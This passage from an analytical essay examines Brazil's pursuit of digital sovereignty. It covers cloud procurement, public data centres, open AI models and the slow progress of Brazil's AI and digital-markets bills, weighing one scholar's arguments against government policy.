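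Their own list of three dominant cloud suppliers already includes Huawei, and a ministry that switches from Amazon to Huawei still cannot repair its own cloud. China's history is also a doubtful argument for buying from China, since the Chinese succeeded by building up their own suppliers. Silveira (2025) notes that China lets foreign companies operate there but does not let them take data out.

A second supplier does help Brazil bargain, however, even when no Brazilian company makes a new product. Dweck said that when the government asked technology companies to install their equipment inside Dataprev, the state firm that handles social-security data, Huawei agreed at once. This helped persuade the others to negotiate. She added that US companies became more flexible after Donald Trump returned to office, partly because they feared losing foreign markets.

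What Brazil's engineers learn will determine whether the country becomes less dependent overall. The government is buying two AI supercomputers, one with Nvidia technology and a less powerful one with Huawei's. Dweck presents the Huawei machine as a chance for technology transfer. The recommendation will look good if Brazilians learn to design or maintain part of such a machine. If they only operate it, Brazil will have two foreign suppliers instead of one, which is safer but not what Silveira means by sovereignty.

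### His remedies and the government's

The 2022 letter went to Lula while he was still a candidate. Silveira picked out four of its proposals a year later:

- a federated infrastructure for the data of universities and research centres, in which many institutions run linked data centres
- tools on that infrastructure for building AI systems, for public and private use
- public money for data centres involving states, cities, universities and non-governmental organisations
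- teams in the science ministry to explore new technologies, with training and incentives that keep skilled people in public service

He said in September 2023 that the government had adopted none of the letter's proposals. He and Xiong also want stronger state technology firms, and they complain that public bodies increasingly buy from large US corporations.

The government has since moved closer to Silveira's position on state companies. Serpro and Dataprev run a "government cloud" for public bodies, which Serpro has called "100% sovereign". Silveira objected in 2025 that it included Big Tech companies as partners. In 2023 he had warned that these companies were selling "sovereign clouds" to hold off demands for truly sovereign ones.

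A 2026 ruling by the federal audit court, described in Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*, gives him a good deal of support. The court found weaknesses in the government cloud that affected national sovereignty and the continuity of services. Amazon's equipment, for instance, depends on outside components for some management functions even when it is installed in a Brazilian state data centre. Serpro answers that its partners have no direct access to the protected data. According to Queiroz, it also admits that the arrangement keeps data and operations in Brazil but gives the country no control over how the platforms develop.

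The planned successor, Nuvem Brasileira ("Brazilian Cloud"), is meant to fix this. Brazilian teams would develop and maintain the software, using open standards so that the state could change suppliers. The project does not cover hardware for now, and ministries will keep buying commercial cloud services where these suit them. At the first market consultation, in September 2026, a manager at Magalu Cloud, a Brazilian provider, asked why there was no minimum level of sovereignty. Officials replied that they were still setting one, since a high minimum might exclude every supplier and a low one would achieve little. The call for partners is due in January 2027.

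This is the closest any recent government has come to attempting Silveira's programme, and it would justify a higher score for basic software today. But other purchases still depend on foreign technology. In September, the government was working to run Microsoft's Office on Serpro's servers, which would bring the data to Brazil but keep Microsoft as the supplier. In November, Capital Digital's *Lula critica poder das big techs, enquanto Dataprev restringe contratos* reported that Dataprev had limited a set of future contracts to firms accredited by international manufacturers, which might exclude Brazilian companies with their own technology.

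Silveira and Xiong called the national AI plan of 2024 a conceptual advance but complained that it set no effective targets for infrastructure under national control, so Big Tech might co-opt the effort. In August 2026 the government put more money behind the plan. Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* put the package at R$2.2 billion, including a supercomputer intended to rank among the world's ten most powerful. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) put it at R$2.5 billion. Publicly owned machines address part of the complaint, although their chips will be foreign.

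He and the government disagree more on data centres. In August 2025 he criticised a finance-ministry plan to attract foreign ones with incentives. He said investors were coming anyway for the renewable energy and water, and that the government had no plan to build data centres for public data and universities. Lula later signed the scheme, Redata. According to Particle.news' *Lula Signs Redata, a Tax-Incentive Regime to Attract Data Centers to Brazil*, it offers tax exemptions on equipment in return for spending 2% of purchases on research and reserving at least 10% of capacity for the Brazilian market. The expected cost was R$5.2 billion in 2026 alone, more than twice the smaller figure for the AI package. Redata lapsed in February 2026, and by June a bill to revive it had stalled in the Senate, according to Particle.news' *Senate Pressed to Pass Redata Tax Breaks for Data Centers*.

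A quota of 10% does little for sovereignty, because a foreign company still owns the building and decides what runs in it. Silveira's claim that investors needed no incentive is harder to accept without figures. The bill's backers say instead that delay will send the investment to rival countries, and they have an obvious interest in saying so.

Serpro now plans to build public data centres. Queiroz, in *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers*, describes negotiations over a 12-megawatt site in Brasília and plans for further centres in São Paulo and Fortaleza. The universities' own federated network, the first item on Silveira's list, remains mostly a campaign demand. The Rede pela Soberania Digital, a network of activists, put something close to it in a ten-point programme for the 2026 elections. José Dirceu, who had announced the free-software policy in 2003, took up the idea as a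 candidate for Congress. But Queiroz (2026), in *Decálogo leva à eleição proposta para reduzir dependência tecnológica do Brasil*, points out that the activists ask politicians for budgets and deadlines without costing most of their own proposals. Silveira does not cost his four proposals either. Lula won re-election in October, and Görgen and Cravo (2026), in *Soberania digital*, see a chance to carry out the whole digital agenda. Without costings, it is hard to say which parts of that agenda the country could afford.

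### Autonomy without a national model

Brazil might get much of what Silveira wants without training a large AI model of its own. He cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost at least US$63 million, and says few countries can afford such models. According to Dweck, the government uses open models, which anyone can download, and Brazilian software picks the best one for each task. A downloaded model runs on the state's own machines, so its maker cannot switch it off or learn from what civil servants type. Using one would have met Silveira's objection to the chat service in SouGov, the civil servants' app.

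Silveira would probably still call this dependence, since he and Xiong rate Brazilian financial start-ups lower for building on Big Tech's pre-trained models. That view is reasonable by his own standards for free software, because makers of open models seldom release all the training data. Brazilians can therefore adapt a model but could not rebuild it, and they depend on its maker to release the next version. But if the maker stopped releasing new versions openly, the state would lose only future improvements, whereas a ministry that rents its AI by the month could lose the service itself.

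The software association ABES defends what it calls "competitive digital sovereignty", meaning local technology that fits into global systems. Silveira (2025) dismisses this as a way to preserve Brazil's subordination. The association's Big Tech members have an interest in this view, but small Brazilian firms also have a reason to share it. By ABES's count, 92.4% of the 9,062 companies that develop software in Brazil have fewer than 100 employees. Most could never build a cloud, and a rule that made computing more expensive would hurt them first.

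Data localisation, a requirement that certain data be stored in the country, could be such a rule. It leaves buyers with fewer suppliers, and backups have to stay in Brazil too. The audit court told Serpro and Dataprev to plan for at least two separate data centres for each supplier. Serpro has platforms from Amazon, Huawei, Google and Oracle, so it would need to install each one twice.

Storing data in Brazil also does little to protect it from US authorities if an American company holds it. As Silveira himself notes, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets those authorities demand data controlled by companies under US jurisdiction, wherever it is stored. He overstates the act's reach when he writes that it could be used to block machines anywhere, because it deals with handing over data under legal procedures. Sanctions are the more likely way to cut off a service. The United States imposed them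 on the Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes from July to December 2025, which left Brazilian banks with international business facing conflicting demands from US and Brazilian law.

The sensible version is therefore narrow. Brazilian operators that hold their own encryption keys would handle the records whose loss or exposure would do the most harm. The 2023 ordinance goes some way towards this. It depends on the government knowing what data it holds, but Dweck admitted in November 2026 that the government does not know all of its own databases (Queiroz, 2026, *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*).

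## Positions on AI and its regulation, 2024 to 2026

Ten weeks before the Senate voted on Brazil's main AI bill, Silveira (2024) addressed what anyone may do with data, a question that keeping data in Brazil does not settle. In *Questões conjunturais sobre a regulação da IA*, he wants to regulate what he calls "actually existing AI". The phrase echoes "actually existing socialism", the old name for life in the Soviet bloc as distinct from socialist theory. He means automated systems that run on very powerful machines, extract patterns from data and classify things by statistical methods. Engineers train such a system by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into a prediction.

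He doesn't argue at length for leaving hypothetical systems aside, but he probably does so because the databases, the computing centres and the companies that own them already exist, so a law can impose duties on them. The harms he lists, such as banks refusing loans because of an applicant's address, also exist already. His description still fits how engineers build AI, but it is rather narrow for what AI now does. Agents that write software and use websites can cause damage by acting, and rules written for systems that classify might not cover this.

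None of Silveira's writings named so far discusses superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. The 2024 article comes closest, citing the researchers Matteo Pasquinelli and Vladan Joler, who argue that opaque algorithms feed an image of AI as alien and out of control, which encourages conspiracy theories. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, who also support regulation in Brazil, recall in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives warned the US Congress of "existential risks" in 2023 and asked for an agency to license AI models. Two years later those warnings had faded and the industry's message in Congress was very different, a change they attribute partly to its alliance with Donald Trump's government. The change is a reason to distrust the executives, but it is little evidence of how large the danger is.

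### The price of a model

Silveira argues for regulation largely because control of AI is concentrated in a few companies. Google searches and questions to ChatGPT produce data, the companies that own these services use the data to improve their models, and better models attract more users. Only a few companies have the machines to do this on a large scale. He therefore doubts that generative AI can be democratic in its present form. He borrows the historian Lewis Mumford's distinction between authoritarian technologies, which are powerful, centralised and unstable, and democratic ones, which are weaker but more flexible and last longer.

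He cites figures to show how fast the cost of training language models rose. In February 2020 the largest model, Microsoft's, had 17 billion parameters, and four months later OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training GPT-3 cost more than US$4 million and used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. For later models, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the computing cost of GPT-4 at US$78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at US$191 million. He calls such costs an almost insurmountable barrier for anyone outside Big Tech.

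Research was also becoming more concentrated. Of the index's notable models for 2023, companies produced 51, universities produced 15, and 21 were joint work between the two. Institutions in the United States produced 61, compared with 21 for the European Union and 15 for China. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models, up from about 60% in 2023. That year 40 of the models were American, 15 Chinese and 3 European. By this measure, his worry about universities looks better founded now than when he wrote.

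The argument from cost has held up less well. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about US$5.6 million, a fourteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. This figure excludes earlier experiments and the price of the chips, so the real cost was higher. But V3 is open-weight (free to download), so a Brazilian university can adapt it without paying for the original training. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

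A government could have afforded to train even Gemini Ultra. Its US$191 million cost is about R$1 billion at late-2026 exchange rates, less than the São Paulo court once planned to pay Microsoft. A state that spent this sum today would still trail the leading companies, whose budgets have grown a great deal. Cheap open models weaken the claim that only Big Tech can build useful AI. They weaken Silveira's claim about infrastructure much less, because serving millions of people still takes data centres full of foreign chips.

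Silveira is careless about what counts as open. He writes that GPT-4 is closed while Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 have open code, but Google offered PaLM 2 only as a service. Anyone could download Llama 2, but Meta's licence barred people from using its output to improve rival models, and Meta did not publish the training data. Llama 2 was not free software by the four freedoms that Silveira championed in 2004.

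He also infers that most chatbot and language-model projects are open, because the number of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 845 in 2011 to about 1.8 million in 2023. That count can include students' homework, so it is weak evidence about the models people use. His claim that Big Tech uses open models to draw developers onto its own infrastructure is more persuasive, since a start-up that adapts a free model on Microsoft's servers still pays Microsoft to rent them.

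### Explaining a decision

Silveira demands that AI systems be transparent, explainable and fully auditable. Transparency means that people can find out what a system is for and what data it uses. Explainability means that they can understand the steps and grounds of its decisions. Full auditability means that social groups can turn to experts who can tell them what a system looks for, how it acts and with what data. He insists on these requirements most firmly where the state decides on rights, because citizens need to know why an office granted or refused a benefit.

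Silveira includes a good objection from Nigam Shah, a professor of biomedical informatics at Stanford, who argues that a model need not be interpretable if it is useful and tested. Doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs, and nobody fully knows how most of them work. But Shah thinks interpretability is essential for decisions on loans, hiring, housing and health-care programmes, which narrows his disagreement with Silveira.

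The exception makes sense, though neither gives this reason in the article, because a bank cannot test its refusals the way a drug trial tests a drug. The trial follows both the patients who took the drug and those who did not, but the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Knowing that the system is usually right also does not help someone whose file contains a mistake.

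Silveira also writes that not even the designers of a neural network know the steps by which it reaches a prediction. Taken literally, this would rule out using neural networks to decide who receives a benefit, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. Ruling them out would probably do little harm, because the law already sets out who qualifies for most benefits, and an office can apply those rules with simple software that prints the reasons for each decision.

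In discussing discrimination, Silveira again draws on Pasquinelli and Joler, who separate three sources of bias. Historical bias is the inequality already present in society. Dataset bias enters when people choose, collect and label the examples. Algorithmic bias arises because a model compresses information, which can exaggerate the other two and erase cultural differences. In Silveira's own, cruder examples, banks give certain postcodes a negative weight, and recruiters tell the software which schools and neighbourhoods to reject. He says managers used to do this in meetings and now do it with algorithms.

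Explaining the algorithm would not stop this, since a bank could openly admit that it rates applicants lower because of their postcode. The law would have to forbid the practice. Silveira comes close to saying so when he quotes the researcher Tarcízio Silva, who wants explainability to cover how a system is planned and whom it benefits or excludes, as well as its code.

An audit might help more, because the expert could submit the same loan application with two different addresses and compare the answers without decoding the model. But Silveira does not say who would choose or pay the experts, or how they would get access to a company's system. A tenants' association with its own expert would be in a much better position than one reading a report the bank commissioned.

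### Roll call in Paraná

Public schools in the southern state of Paraná use facial recognition to take attendance. By May 2023 the technology had reached 1,600 schools, according to the state government's news agency. Silveira calls it useless and highly dangerous. It collects biometric data, which the LGPD treats as sensitive, from children and teenagers. He thinks the government does this only because it does not trust its teachers' roll calls, and he complains that the data protection authorities did not stop it.

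Taking attendance by facial recognition saves perhaps a couple of minutes per lesson. If the software recognised 99% of pupils correctly, a class of 30 would still have about one wrong mark in every three roll calls, so the teacher would have to check the list anyway. The state also holds a store of children's faces, and a child whose data leak cannot change her face as she would a password. The LGPD lets public bodies process sensitive data without consent when a public policy requires it, but it is hard to see why attendance requires such data when calling out names works.

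Transparency and explainability hardly matter in this case. Parents know what the cameras are for, and explaining how the software matched a face would not reassure them. Silveira's main objection is to the state collecting the data at all, so he needs prohibitions as well as disclosure.

More broadly, he fears that software will take decisions away from teachers. He thinks chatbots make very different classrooms more alike, despite the promise of personal tuition, because their training data come mainly from rich countries. Education companies can cut costs by replacing teachers with recorded lessons. Pupils use chatbots to avoid reading books and writing essays, and he asks how a ChatGPT summary of a novel by the nineteenth-century writer Machado de Assis could teach a child to read. He also accuses the governments of Paraná and São Paulo of trying to reduce pupils' inattention with games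 when the cause may be poverty at home.

He accepts that teachers may use generative AI to prepare lessons, though he doesn't think they need it. He cites no studies of learning, and his example of a summary that replaces the book is a little too easy. Such a summary surely does harm, but that doesn't show that a program does harm when it sets an exercise and leaves the pupil to solve it. His point about autonomy doesn't depend on such evidence. Teachers lose some control over their lessons if the state obliges them to use the software, but they lose nothing if they are free to ignore it.

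### What the Senate passed

The Senate approved the AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024, with four senators recorded against, according to the official record of its passage (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The bill sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses, and requires an assessment of the effects on people's rights for systems it classes as high-risk. Someone affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and demand that a human review it. These provisions meet much of what Silveira wants for decisions about loans and benefits.

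Silveira names no bill in his article, but he complains that Brazil's debates on regulation hardly discuss sovereignty. The Senate's text largely supports his complaint. Its main duties concern risks and rights, and they would apply equally to Brazilian and American systems. This is defensible, since a safety law need not also be an industrial policy. But the law could work as intended and still leave Brazil as dependent on foreign AI as before.

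The text also falls short of his other demands. An early draft required developers to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before putting it on the market. The rapporteur's report, published by Senado Federal, describes an amendment to delete those provisions. The committee rejected it, but the final text made the assessment voluntary for most developers. That weakens the rest of the law, because a company that never assesses its system may never discover that it is high-risk. The committee accepted part of another amendment, closer to Silveira's position, which concerned public information on the state's own high-risk systems and a public database of AI.

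The bill bans real-time remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in places open to the public. It makes exceptions for criminal investigations with a judge's approval, finding missing people and arresting fugitives, among other purposes. Brazilian police already scan crowds for wanted people, so the exceptions allow much of what the ban seems to prohibit. The ban would probably not apply to Paraná's classrooms, which are not open to the public, though the bill lists monitoring students as high-risk.

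Civil-society groups still backed the bill. Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, told Brasil de Fato (2024) that the text secured the minimum for the safe use of AI and that the Chamber of Deputies should take up further amendments. She considered the bill urgent because Brazilians were already building and using AI systems. Two years later, Brazil still lacks that minimum, although some supporters had accepted a weak text in the hope of getting it sooner.

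The industry argues that regulation delays or blocks innovation. Silveira answers that large companies want room to experiment with profitable products regardless of the social consequences. He compares the harms to pollution, which economists call a negative externality because the harm falls on people other than the polluter. The comparison justifies some regulation, but it does not show that any particular rule's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

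He also does not address the objection that should worry him most, that a demanding law could strengthen the companies he wants to restrain. Lawyers and audits cost a firm of twenty people almost as much as they cost Google. Sorting systems by risk reduces this problem because most small firms do not build anything dangerous, but start-ups in health or credit would still face it.

Delay also hurts businesses. In its study of the bill, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, wrote that some sectors depend on clear guidelines for using AI. When Congress postponed the vote in 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described a regulatory vacuum in which companies still had to adapt immediately to the electoral court's strict rules for that year's campaign.

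### The lobbies and the Chamber

Silveira blames the silence about sovereignty on neoliberal thinking, ignorance of how other countries are bringing strategic technologies home, and lobbying. He writes that Big Tech's lobbyists work to keep data extraction unrestricted wherever the companies operate.

The lobbying on the AI bill was partly public. On 4 September 2024, the day a journal accepted Silveira's article, the Senate committee held a hearing on self-regulation. Of the five speakers it invited, two came from organisations in Washington, one of them the Information Technology Industry Council, and a third represented Brazil's national confederation of industry. Speaking at a hearing is ordinary politics and doesn't prove improper influence. Shortly before the vote, the rapporteur took social networks' content recommendation systems off the high-risk list, which is more suggestive of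 influence. The change suited the platforms, but right-wing senators who feared censorship had also demanded it.

The same mixture of forces stopped Bill 2630 of 2020, the "fake news bill", which would have given platforms new duties over the content they carry. In May 2023 Google put a link on its Brazilian home page to a text attacking the bill, and the next day the Chamber called off the vote. In April 2024 Arthur Lira, then the Chamber's president, passed the subject to a working group, which in practice shelved the bill. Google's campaign fits Silveira's account of lobbying very well, but the bill also faced strong opposition from conservative and evangelical deputies and might have failed even without the campaign.

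The AI bill has moved slowly since it reached the Chamber in March 2025. In September, Data Privacy Brasil submitted its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) to the special committee examining the bill. In December, President Lula sent Congress a companion bill on the system of bodies that would enforce the law, according to IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026). The data protection authority would lead that system. The government presumably sent a separate bill because, under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that give federal agencies new duties.

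In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the AI bill and said that progress depended on an agreement with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. The Chamber did not vote before the October elections. By 1 October, 37 other proposals had been attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In November, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described the bill as still in the Chamber and discussed a provision that would make AI developers pay rights holders. The deputies had still not voted on the bill in early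 December.

Parts of Silveira's programme may become law through other bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers. It provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). These provisions are close to the demands in his article, though a committee vote is only an early step.

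On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed Bill 4675/25, a separate bill on market concentration that would create a department for digital markets inside Cade, the competition authority. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, Cade could impose special obligations on companies of "systemic relevance", such as making their systems work with those of competitors. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have required a prior conviction before Cade could designate a company, and another from the left-wing party Psol that would have stopped companies from charging for the connection between systems. The bill now goes to the Senate.

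Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026) reported that the American companies had resisted the bill, so their lobbying does not always succeed. The bill may have passed partly because it avoids content moderation, the subject on which Bill 2630 had failed. Motta stressed in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* that the bill expressly forbids any interference in moderation.
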